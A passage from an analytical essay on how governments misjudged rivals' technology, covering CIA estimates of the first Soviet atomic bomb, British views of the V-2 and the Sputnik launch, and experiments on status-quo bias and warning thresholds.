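Pyke does not think these errors were the main cause of the early Allied defeats. The Allies did not know where or when Japan would strike, and they had too few forces in the region to stop it. At Pearl Harbor the army's anti-aircraft guns were unmanned and its aircraft were parked in rows, so even a perfect estimate of the B5N would have done little good. But some American pilots died because they met the Zero without knowing what it could do, and air bases in the Philippines and defences at Singapore were unprepared for the range of Japanese aircraft. American pilots soon learned enough from their first encounters with the Zero to work out tactics against it.

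The torpedo did more lasting damage. Mahnken (2011), in *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea*, points out that the US Navy lost all but one of the major battles around Guadalcanal between August 1942 and February 1943, even though it had radar. American captains often held a steady course while firing because they believed they were out of torpedo range. At Savo Island, the worst of these defeats, the Allies lost four heavy cruisers and 1,023 men. Cox attributes the wartime loss of seven American cruisers, nine destroyers and more than 3,100 sailors to the Type 93. A better estimate of the torpedo would have saved only some of them, because American crews had also trained too little for fighting at night. Pyke considers surprise and confusion more important than the torpedo even in the defeat at Savo Island.

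American intelligence correctly judged that Japan could not sustain a long war against the United States, and this weakness decided the outcome. Attachés reported for twenty years that Japan lacked the necessary oil, steel, machine tools and skilled workers. The United States itself supplied 80 to 90 per cent of Japan's oil. The historian H. P. Willmott has calculated that if Japan had sunk every major American warship at the outset and lost none of its own, the United States would still have had the larger fleet by mid-1944. After Japan's surrender, Allan Dunning, a US Navy captain in Tokyo, told Time magazine that Japanese researchers had been as ambitious as American ones but that the country had failed to coordinate production with their findings.

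American officials tended to assume that Japan's leaders shared this correct judgement and would therefore avoid a war. The same kind of mirror-imaging later affected estimates of Soviet bombs and rockets. In December 1940 the Secretaries of State, War and Navy thought it "more probable" that Japan would pursue its aims in South-East Asia without fighting. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism* defends them up to a point, since Japan had no firm plan to attack until the autumn of 1941. But Pyke thinks the failure to discover what Japan's leaders intended did far more damage in the first months of the war than any mistake about their weapons.

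## How does a country's own experience mislead its estimates of a rival?

In August 1945 the United States was the only country that had built an atomic bomb. The work had taken three and a half years, while Germany had tried and failed. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Gordin, points out that anyone estimating how long the Soviet Union would need had only these two cases to reason from. American analysts took their own country as the model. They had little choice, but treating one's own country as the model for a rival is how mirror-imaging starts. The Soviet bomb is a good case for studying it because the estimates are now public, along with the recollections of one of the men who worked on them.

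### How wrong were the estimates?

The Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA in 1947, first estimated when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in October 1946, in a single paragraph of a report on Soviet weapons. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the estimated dates changed over the next three years.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
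|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. American aircraft soon picked up debris from the test. Yet on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test, some CIA analysts issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the date for the first Soviet bomb, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents. Steury observes that analysis had made the estimates "more precise but less accurate".

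Accounts of how far US intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet nuclear test differ by years. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was a few months. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts it at nearly three years, and Burr, in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, puts it at one to four. Most of the disagreement is about which predicted date to count from. The test came about ten months before the earliest date in the final estimates and almost four years before the most probable one, so "nearly three years" matches neither.

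Hillenkoetter was counting from the earliest date, which made his agency's error look smaller. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), he had told Truman that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". A president relying on that wording would have expected the American monopoly to last until about 1953. When the chairman of the congressional committee read out the mid-1953 date, Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

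### The American timetable

The CIA's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers, but Soviet secrecy was so strict that by March 1948 the agency's officers abroad reported no useful scientific information coming out. So the analysts looked at what a bomb project would need, such as factories, equipment and uranium, and used American experience to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

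In their report of June 1947, the analysts first asked what stage the Soviet project had reached. A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium, or a rare form of uranium. The analysts thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken two years and seven months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945. The analysts added this time to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". They then allowed for Soviet difficulties, and in later reports this allowance moved the most probable date to mid-1953.

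Steury's conclusion that American experience was not a valid guide to the Soviet timetable is too harsh on one step of the estimate, the interval between first reactor and first bomb test. The Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval of two years and seven months gives late July 1949, about five weeks before the actual test. The close match was partly luck, because spying sped up the Soviet project while a war-damaged economy slowed it. The analysts went wrong by counting from a date about six months too late and then adding three years for difficulties.

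### Uranium and export restrictions

The allowance for difficulties depended mainly on uranium. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 per cent. An Anglo-American trust had bought up 97 per cent of the world's known supply. British intelligence also assumed uranium was scarce, but its forecast of a Soviet bomb by January 1951 was wrong by much less.

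But "known supply" meant little, because hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, when it had few uses except as a yellow pigment. The geological surveys behind the American figures dated from that time. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western analysts had no direct evidence of, although they knew that a German mining expert was prospecting for the Soviets near Tashkent.

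In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that previous estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The CIA kept 1950 and 1953 as its two dates for the first Soviet bomb, but raised its forecast of the 1955 stockpile to at most 50 bombs if the first came in 1950, or 20 if it came in 1953. This was inconsistent. If a shortage of uranium was delaying the first bomb, the higher uranium estimate should have brought the dates forward, and if the shortage limited only the number of bombs, it had never been a reason to expect a delay.

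The analysts also trusted the export restrictions that the United States had imposed in April 1946 on equipment for processing uranium. In March 1948 they reported that Soviet atomic plants were short of laboratory equipment and working close to capacity. Steury thinks that they based this report largely on the assumption that the restrictions were working, and that the same assumption probably explains why the expected date of the first Soviet bomb slipped to 1953.

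There was evidence that the restrictions leaked. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, describes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* a Soviet purchasing group that worked in New York from 1946 to 1948. It bought about three million dollars' worth of goods, apparently for the atomic project, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. Even when a restriction stopped a sale, the analysts could not tell how long it had delayed the Soviets, a problem that has returned with American controls on chips. Lowenhaupt thought the main certain effect was that Soviet bloc industries learned to make more things for themselves.

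### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, walked into an office in Berlin and reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day, which trucks were taking away for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January the Americans had confirmed the story and learned that the Soviets required 30 tons a month, distilled to make it exceptionally pure. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that his section had been waiting for this lead.

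Calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into uranium metal, the fuel for a reactor. Lowenhaupt's colleagues checked whether the Soviet order had an innocent explanation. American companies made only three to five tons of calcium a year for civilian purposes. (Steury gives this as total American production, but Lowenhaupt says that it left out sales to the atomic programme.) Wartime Germany had used more, about five tons a month for radio valves, but that calcium was only 95 per cent pure. The Soviet order allowed less than one part per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons and can stop a reactor, and no ordinary industry needed calcium that pure.

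The evidence improved during 1947. A source at Bitterfeld provided papers for three railway wagons of calcium that left on 26 July for Elektrostal, near Moscow. A team of German specialists was making uranium metal there for the Soviets. An American laboratory analysed samples and found them pure enough for atomic use. A British agent inside the factory later supplied monthly shipping figures, box by box.

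Thirty tons of calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The June 1947 report accepted that the Soviets seemed to be preparing two large plutonium reactors, but judged Soviet ore reserves too small to supply them. It estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground, which would have lasted less than four years at 60 tons a month. The calcium and ore figures conflicted, and the report kept its ore estimate.

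Even on the analysts' own figures, the Soviets had enough uranium to start on a first bomb. The oxide in hand contained more than 400 tons of uranium, and the analysts later estimated that the initial loading of two reactors would need only 200 tons. The supposed shortage was an argument only against a large Soviet arsenal in the 1950s.

The calcium and ore estimates conflicted until the test. In mid-1949 the stock of distilled calcium was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the estimated ore supply was enough for probably 850 tons and possibly 1,320. The analysts settled on a single reactor. The specialists had considered the calcium at length but relied on the ore estimate instead, so Burr is not quite right that the CIA's estimators failed to consider it.

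Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a rough idea of how sure they had to be of the ore estimate for this to make sense. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody at the CIA used them. Suppose a Soviet government with plenty of uranium had a 50 per cent chance of placing such an order for calcium, and one without it had a 2 per cent chance. The order is then 25 times as likely if the uranium exists, so an analyst should multiply the odds of plentiful uranium by 25. If planning in Moscow was so chaotic that a government short of uranium had a 10 per cent chance of placing the order, the multiplier falls to 5.

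| Initial probability that the Soviets had plenty of uranium | After the calcium evidence (odds × 25) | After the calcium evidence (odds × 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 56% |
| 10% | 74% | 36% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% |

With the larger multiplier, an analyst would have to start about 99 per cent sure that uranium was scarce to still believe it with much confidence afterwards. Old surveys of a metal that few people had looked for could not justify that much certainty. The right-hand column is the analysts' best defence, and they did have reports that the project was going badly. Hillenkoetter told Truman that the lack of progress had disturbed the "highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947. But that defence weakened as the shipments continued, because a government that had ordered calcium by mistake would probably have cut the order.

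The Bitterfeld papers also contained a clue to when the first Soviet reactor had started. In November 1946 Soviet officials sent the factory a list of permitted impurities that they had worked out from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced it with a much more realistic one. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues attributed the change to measurements on a mock-up about a tenth of the size of a reactor. He later realised that the Soviets could improve the list because their first reactor had begun working at Christmas 1946.

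### Assuming that the Soviets would do it the American way

Outside the CIA, some people reasoned from American experience much more crudely. In the autumn of 1945 Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, gave Congress estimates of 5 to 20 years for a Soviet bomb. He had consulted the companies that built the American plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, quotes a DuPont official who recalled that workers at an ammonia plant the company had built in Moscow "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy the Tennessee plant that separated uranium by forcing gas through more than five million fine barriers. In 1948 Groves wrote that they could not build a bomb within a decade even if they had all the American blueprints, which weighed more than 230 tons.

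Houghton calls this a classic case of mirror-imaging. Groves had assumed that any country would have to do at least everything his own project did. The Americans had built several kinds of plant at once because they did not know which would work. The Soviet Union chose plutonium for its first bomb, so it did not need Rafferty's barriers. Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, had said that a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years, which was about right.

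The specialists made a subtler mistake of the same kind. A plutonium reactor can use either graphite or heavy water, a rare form of water, to slow its neutrons. The Americans had firm evidence that the Soviets were producing heavy water but had heard no rumours that they were making sufficiently pure graphite. In July 1949 R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, told his superiors in a note that if the Soviets used only heavy water, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson did not rule out graphite. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that he was using graphite because it was quicker.

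The strict Soviet specification for calcium also pointed to graphite reactors, which tolerate far fewer impurities than heavy-water ones. According to Lowenhaupt, nobody drew this conclusion because the United States, having learned to make very pure uranium, used it in both kinds of reactor, and he and his colleagues assumed that the Russians might do the same. Arneson also used American precedent to discount reports of a finished Soviet plant that seemed designed to extract plutonium. He suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract, "as we did during the war".

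Groves was right about some of the constraints. Gordin accepts that uranium shortages, ruined industry and civilian needs slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves was thinking of their effect on a normal economy. Stalin could divert resources from an impoverished population without fear of unrest, and could take whole factories from Eastern Europe. He could therefore pursue a project that no American government could have justified in peacetime.

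Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues generally made better estimates. Leo Szilard told Congress in 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. There were exceptions, such as Arthur Compton, who had directed the laboratory that built the first reactor and said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Gordin notes that people with more access to American secrets tended to give later dates. They knew how difficult the industrial work had been, and Groves also knew how much uranium he had bought. This accurate knowledge made them more confident in estimates that were too late.

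Gordin also warns that many of these forecasts predicted different things. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing one weapon or owning an arsenal. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. So many people gave that number that it looked like a consensus.

### Hubris, espionage and other explanations

Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. He wrote that it had not occurred to his section that the Russians might know what they were doing, and that the American estimate of their uranium was too low. His account is more credible because he was criticising his own work, although he wrote it long after the event. Hubris fairly describes the mistake of June 1947, but it explains less about 1948, when the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium without changing its predicted date for the first Soviet bomb.

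Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have distrusted information from spies and preferred hard data. But Lowenhaupt's colleagues re-interviewed engineers, consulted Union Carbide and had samples analysed, and by 1948 they were using the results in their estimates. They plainly believed their sources about Bitterfeld but doubted the inference from calcium in Germany to uranium in Russia. The ore figures only looked like hard data. After the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the estimates had rested entirely on geological reasoning.

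Lack of attention probably explains why the CIA's estimates office was still repeating the old date for the Soviet bomb in September 1949, but it does not explain why the specialists, who worked on little else, had supplied that date. The office produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the Italian election seemed more urgent.

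Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviets detailed information, which Burr estimates saved them a year or two. The CIA did not allow for this, and in July 1950 it still thought the Soviets had gained nothing from espionage. Without the spies, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951, two or three years before the date the CIA considered most probable. Espionage could therefore explain all of the CIA's error on the earliest date, but at most about half of its error on the most probable date.

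Low regard for Soviet science was widespread. According to Houghton, Truman wondered how "those Asiatics" had built an atomic bomb. There was public evidence against this view. Time reported a study by RAND, an American defence research organisation, of papers published in 1939 and 1940. It concluded that Soviet nuclear physics had then been as advanced as any in the world. But contempt for Soviet physicists had little to do with the CIA's calculation, which was about ore and equipment. Such contempt mattered more for Groves and the industrialists, though they mostly doubted Soviet factories.

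Houghton's own explanation in *The Nuclear Spies* is that the United States had broken up the centralised organisation that Groves used to investigate the German bomb project during the war. The reviewers in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) reject this. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure about the German project only once their armies had captured its scientists and laboratories, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Nancy Gallagher adds that Groves would have imposed his own beliefs on any organisation he ran. She thinks he and his allies wanted to believe the Soviet project was slow because that supported their case against sharing control of atomic energy.

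Gallagher and Joshua Rovner mostly blame the exclusion of independent scientists after the war. More of them might have helped, but the CIA's section already had physicists, and Robert Oppenheimer, the most famous of the scientists who lost influence, later admitted that his own forecast had been "a bad guess". McDonnell's point about access is stronger. The lack of information from inside the Soviet Union made some error almost unavoidable, as Japanese secrecy had before 1941. The uranium assumption then determined the direction of the error, because the analysts used it to discount their best evidence.

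### Britain and the V-2

British experts had made a similar mistake about German rockets a few years earlier. In 1943, reports from agents and prisoners suggested that Germany was developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Churchill's government asked a junior minister, Duncan Sandys, to investigate. The physicist R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, describes the dispute that followed in his memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978).

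Britain's official rocket experts worked with cordite, a solid explosive. A solid-fuel rocket burns its fuel in the container that stores it, so the whole container has to be strong enough to withstand the pressure, which makes it heavy. The experts therefore concluded that a rocket able to reach London from France would weigh between 60 and 100 tons and carry several tons of explosive. They also expected it to need an enormous launcher, so the people studying aerial photographs looked for one.

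Lord Cherwell, the physicist who was Churchill's scientific adviser, started from the same premises and drew the opposite conclusion, that a rocket so heavy was too impractical for the Germans to be building. At a meeting with Churchill in June 1943, he suggested that the objects photographed at Peenemünde were dummies, meant to distract the British from something else, perhaps a pilotless aircraft. Jones replied that a hoax made no sense because it would invite Britain to bomb one of Germany's most important research stations. He understood how the rocket worked no better than the experts did, but he argued that several independent sources had reported it and that the British could believe in it without knowing how to build it. The Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde that August.

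The weapon was the V-2. It weighed about 13 tons at launch, carried a one-ton warhead and had a range of about 200 miles. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, which pumps drew from light tanks into a small combustion chamber. This made a large difference. The speed a rocket can reach, leaving aside gravity and air resistance, is

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the weight at launch, m₁ the weight once the fuel has gone, and ln the natural logarithm. Fuel and oxygen made up about two-thirds of the V-2's weight, so m₀ / m₁ was a little over 3. If a heavy casing had cut that share to half, the ratio would have been 2, and the speed about 40 per cent lower. Range rises roughly with the square of speed, so the rocket would have gone only about a third as far.

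Britain had experience with liquid-fuel rocket motors, but the people with the authority to judge the reports of a rocket had a different kind of experience. Isaac Lubbock, an engineer in the oil industry, had been running a small motor on petrol and liquid oxygen. In the autumn of 1943 he told the inquiry that such a motor could explain the reports. The cordite experts resisted the idea, and Cherwell still predicted that the reports would prove unfounded.

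Over the next year Jones worked out the rocket's true size from prisoners, captured documents and the wreckage of test rockets that had come down in Sweden and Poland. By late August 1944 he had concluded it weighed about 12 tons and carried a warhead of about one ton. The first V-2s hit London on 8 September. They needed only a small stand on firm ground, not a large launcher, so Allied aircraft had almost no fixed sites to bomb.

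Reports of a one-ton warhead had reached London earlier, but officials doubted them because building such an elaborate rocket to deliver so little seemed absurd. They were right that the rocket was poor value. A bomber could carry more explosive and be reused, and the V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain, far fewer than the government had feared. Jones thought Germany had built the rocket partly because its leaders found the idea romantic. Cherwell had asked what a sensible British government would do with the same resources, but the German government was not choosing on that basis.

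## Why do warnings about a rival's technology often fail to change policy?

Experts gave their governments poor estimates of the V-2 and the Soviet bomb. The US government had fairly good estimates before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, but it was still unprepared for the consequences. Many Americans took the launch as proof that Soviet technology had overtaken their own, and politicians and journalists accused the CIA of failing to warn the country.

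In *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), Ryan and Keeley use declassified records to argue that the accusation was wrong. They had some reason to defend the CIA, since Ryan was an analyst there and Keeley was a member of its History Staff (Code and Dagger, *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017). The CIA's statement for the sixtieth anniversary, *Sputnik* (2017), also says that the launch stunned the public but not officials. Hindsight may have influenced which documents Ryan and Keeley quote, but most of their evidence is estimates and memos that officials wrote before the launch.

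### What the government knew about Sputnik

In the summer of 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme of nearly 70 countries that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Ryan and Keeley's documents show how the CIA's view of who would launch first developed.

| Date | CIA judgement |
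|---|---|
| September 1954 | Either superpower could almost certainly launch a small satellite within three years |
| December 1955 | The Soviets could have a simple satellite by 1958 |
| January 1956 | They could launch in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no effort |
| October 1956 | They could launch in early 1957 |
| March 1957 | They could launch in 1957 and would probably make a major effort to be first |
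| 5 July 1957 | The evidence was too thin to put a probability on any date |

In April 1957 the agency saw signs that the Soviets were preparing a launch, but could not tell whether it would carry a satellite or test an intercontinental missile. On 17 July it reported that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague "we will launch it this September or October". On 30 September, four days before the launch, it passed on another Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still being tested.

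Ryan and Keeley call this a success because the CIA gave accurate strategic warning, even though it could not predict the day of the launch. In its own 1958 review, the CIA was more modest. It was proud of having said that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, but it had never predicted that they would. Herbert Scoville, who had run the agency's scientific intelligence, later told trainees that his office "guessed right, but still did not succeed", because it had few hard facts to persuade anyone with. Still, a president who knew in March that the Soviets could launch that year, and would probably try hard to be first, had enough information to decide whether that mattered to him.

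The public had much less information, because the estimates were secret and the CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress. Representative William Minshall, who accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch", was almost certainly not one of them. Yet Soviet scientists had been talking about their satellite for years, and that summer one told the Soviet press that the launch would come within months. American newspapers and their readers could have known roughly what to expect, but few had taken the announcements seriously.

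President Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Photographs from the secret U-2 spy aircraft had shown him that Soviet long-range missiles were not far ahead of American ones, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. In November Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused. Without that evidence, his critics assumed the worst, which helped to start the scare about a "missile gap".

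### Why Eisenhower chose the slower rocket

CIA officials had wanted the United States to launch first. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an aide to Dulles, proposed an American satellite for the sake of prestige and warned that a Soviet one could threaten national security. The following April he complained that the Pentagon was moving towards a decision at a pace "little better than glacial". Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, wrote in May 1955 that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose". That month Eisenhower approved a policy paper acknowledging that the first country to launch would gain considerable prestige.

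Even so, in autumn 1955 the administration chose Vanguard, a Naval Research Laboratory project. Vanguard would carry better scientific instruments than its competitors, but two stages of its rocket were still in development, so it could not fly before 1958. The Army had offered to launch a year earlier with the Redstone, a missile it already had.

Eisenhower accepted the delay for several reasons. He did not want satellite work to slow the long-range missile programme, which he considered more important, or to expose military technology to the Soviets. He also wanted to establish "freedom of space", the principle that any country's satellite may pass over any other country. If a peaceful scientific satellite flew over other countries first and nobody objected, the United States would have a better claim to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union later.

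The plan to keep science apart from the military was partly for show, since the United States had no civilian rocket programme and Vanguard came from a Navy laboratory. Karl Weber, who wrote the CIA's internal history of its scientific office, thought the project was repeating work already done. The argument about spy satellites was stronger. Sputnik even helped Eisenhower on this point, because once it had crossed the United States without permission, Moscow had a weaker case against American satellites crossing Soviet territory.

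Eisenhower and the CIA largely agreed about when the Soviets could launch, but disagreed about how much it mattered to be first. Scoville believed that firmer facts would have made his warnings more persuasive. Ryan and Keeley doubt that better information about Soviet plans would have changed Eisenhower's mind, and they are probably right, because a more precise date does not persuade someone who thinks the race is not worth running.

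Status-quo bias could explain why Eisenhower stayed with Vanguard as the warnings grew firmer, but not why the United States chose it in 1955, when the country had no existing satellite programme. In May 1956, with costs rising, the National Security Council discussed whether to continue. Eisenhower said he had never been "notably enthusiastic" about the satellite, but that the United States could not back out after announcing it. According to him, nobody ever asked for money to speed up the work. But a president who cared little about prestige in both 1955 and 1957 would have acted the same way without any bias.

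The original choice was defensible, but the administration's failure to do more to limit a loss of prestige that its own policy paper had implied is harder to defend. The Army put an American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, so it could probably have served as a backup earlier, though this would have taken some resources from its missile work. An easier step would have been to tell Americans in the summer of 1957 that the Soviets might well launch first and to explain why the United States was not hurrying. That would have revealed no secrets, since the Soviets had already announced their plans.

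### Experiments on status-quo bias

Testing whether people favour an existing policy merely because it exists requires holding everything else constant, which is possible only in an experiment. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students in Boston and at Harvard a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. Some students saw a neutral list of options, while others saw the same options with one described as the current arrangement.

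In one question a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When the four possible splits appeared as a neutral list, 18 per cent of students chose to give 70 per cent of the money to cars. When that was already the commission's policy, 52 per cent chose it. Across all the questions of this type, options usually did best as the status quo, worse in a neutral list and worst when something else was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations:

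share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in a neutral list

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × its share in a neutral list

So if two options would split a group evenly, making one of them the status quo would raise its share to about 59 per cent. The equations also imply that unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 10 per cent of people would choose from a neutral list rises to about 25 per cent, while one that 90 per cent would choose rises only to about 92 per cent.

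The status quo also affected decisions about quantities. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. The difference of 200,000 in the earlier allocation changed the students' average by about 50,000, even though they had the same information about how much water each side needed.

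A government that receives a warning has usually chosen a policy already and must decide whether the news justifies changing it. In the experiment closest to this situation, Samuelson and Zeckhauser had students lease aircraft for an airline, first under one economic forecast and then under the opposite one. In the clearest version, 79 per cent of students chose a large fleet under a bad forecast if they had seen a good one first, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the bad forecast first. But only two of the four versions produced significant results, so the bias towards an earlier choice is less certain here than in the simpler questions.

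They also looked at real decisions at Harvard, where only about 3 per cent of employees changed their health insurance each year. Among those aged 21 to 31, 27 per cent of long-standing members had the traditional Blue Cross plan, against 6 per cent of recent members. Some of this loyalty was surely sensible. Many of those who had rejected the other new plans may have wanted to keep their doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that also let members choose their own doctors, 466 people moved to it from the old plan in one year.

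Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, using two groups of just over 300 Americans each. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. Their results supported the bias in three of the four questions, most strongly in the one about the highway budget, but not in the one about changing the colour of a car on order.

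Changing a car's colour costs nothing and has no uncertain consequences. In the other questions, participants could have imagined unstated drawbacks, such as the trouble of moving house for a new job, or assumed that the highway commission had a good reason for its existing budget. If so, the experiments partly measure a reasonable assumption that existing policies were chosen for a reason. Officials make the same assumption, and they often know the reason.

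Politicians seem no less prone to status quo bias than other people. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave similar tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, who kept to policies described as the status quo more than ordinary citizens did. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* shows that 377 politicians completed this task. They did so in interviews, while the citizens answered online, so some of the difference may come from the setting.

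The same study tested whether past losses make politicians keep funding something that is failing. It described a government loan programme that had cost $500 million and returned less than promised, and asked whether to spend another $100 million on it. Eighty-four per cent of politicians agreed, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it looks, because officials in the scenario predicted that the extra money would recover the whole earlier loss as well as its own cost. Anyone who believed them should have agreed. And if past losses were driving the decision, larger losses should have increased support, but 81 per cent of politicians agreed after a loss of $200 million and 86 per cent after a loss of $50 million.

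These experiments show that many people, including elected politicians, lean towards an existing policy in hypothetical cases, but not how a government will respond to a foreign threat. None tested intelligence analysts or included the advisers, rival departments and budgets that shape a real decision. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real life, because people have defended their past choices in public and may not notice that they have a decision to make. The last point fits Eisenhower's remark that nobody had asked him to speed up Vanguard. But a rival department can also force a government to reconsider, and the experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. They also cannot identify bias in a single decision, because researchers detect it by comparing groups that start from different policies. For 1957, there is no comparison group in which the Army's rocket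 was the existing plan.

### Reading evidence through existing beliefs

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that much of what looks like stubbornness is an ordinary way of handling poor information. Most reports that reach an intelligence agency are ambiguous and some are false, so analysts have to interpret them using what is already known. An analyst who changed their mind with every new report would be wrong more often.

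Jervis studied how the CIA failed to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran, who left the country in January 1979. CIA analysts believed that the Shah would use force if protests seriously threatened his rule, so as long as he held back, they could infer that the threat was not serious. The belief was plausible, but only his fall could clearly refute it, and by then a warning was useless. Jervis found a similar problem in the mistaken 2002 judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons before, so analysts took the lack of direct evidence as a sign that he was hiding them again. Jervis concluded that better analysis would have made them less confident but would probably not have led them to the opposite answer.

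Some people at the CIA treated the evidence about Sputnik similarly. Eloise Page, who worked in the unit that collected scientific intelligence, recalled years later that by May 1957 the unit had narrowed the launch to between 20 September and 4 October. She said that Colonel Jack White, who headed a committee that could have sent this to policymakers, refused because the information came from the Soviets and he did not believe anything they said. She may have remembered the warning as earlier than it was, since the earliest such report that Ryan and Keeley could find dates from July.

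White's rule was too rigid, but he had some reason to be suspicious of Soviet statements. In April 1956 the CIA had reported that Leonid Sedov, whom it considered the lead scientist of the Soviet satellite programme, said his country might not have a satellite ready in time for the Geophysical Year. CIA staff could not tell whether the programme was in trouble or Sedov wanted the Americans to relax. Because Soviet statements might be deceptive, an analyst could reasonably give each one little weight, but White gave them none, so no number of consistent statements from different scientists could have changed his mind. American observers made the same mistake in the 1930s when they credited every good Japanese aircraft to a foreign designer.

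### Why more warnings can mean less protection

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who use intelligence, sometimes from the analysts, and seldom from the people who collect it. If a government has plenty of imperfect warning and decides against costly precautions, Betts considers the result at least as much a policy failure as an intelligence failure. His argument fits Sputnik well.

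Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes a paradox in Betts's work: accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures will keep happening. Hindsight partly explains why such signals can always be found, because a few of an agency's thousands of reports will nearly always turn out to be right. Hindsight also partly explains early notice in scientific papers and patents.

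An agency can miss fewer dangers by warning on weaker evidence, but it will raise more false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it watches 100 foreign weapons programmes and that ten of them will produce a serious threat.

| | Strict standard of evidence | Loose standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats that bring a warning (of 10) | 5 | 9 |
| Harmless programmes that bring a warning (of 90) | 9 | 36 |
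| Total warnings | 14 | 45 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 36% | 20% |

With the loose standard the agency misses only one threat instead of five, but four out of five of its warnings are wrong. A minister who cannot tell the good warnings from the bad should act when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the warning is right, L the damage that a response would prevent, and C the cost of the response. If the response costs 30 per cent of the damage, the minister should act on every warning under the strict standard, because 36 per cent is more than 30, and on none under the loose one. The more sensitive agency would then leave the country with no protection at all, even though the minister is perfectly rational.

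If the response costs only 10 per cent of the damage, responding to every warning is worthwhile under either standard, and the looser standard protects the country against nine threats instead of five. Weak warnings are therefore most useful when the country can take a cheap precaution, such as preparing the public for a Soviet satellite.

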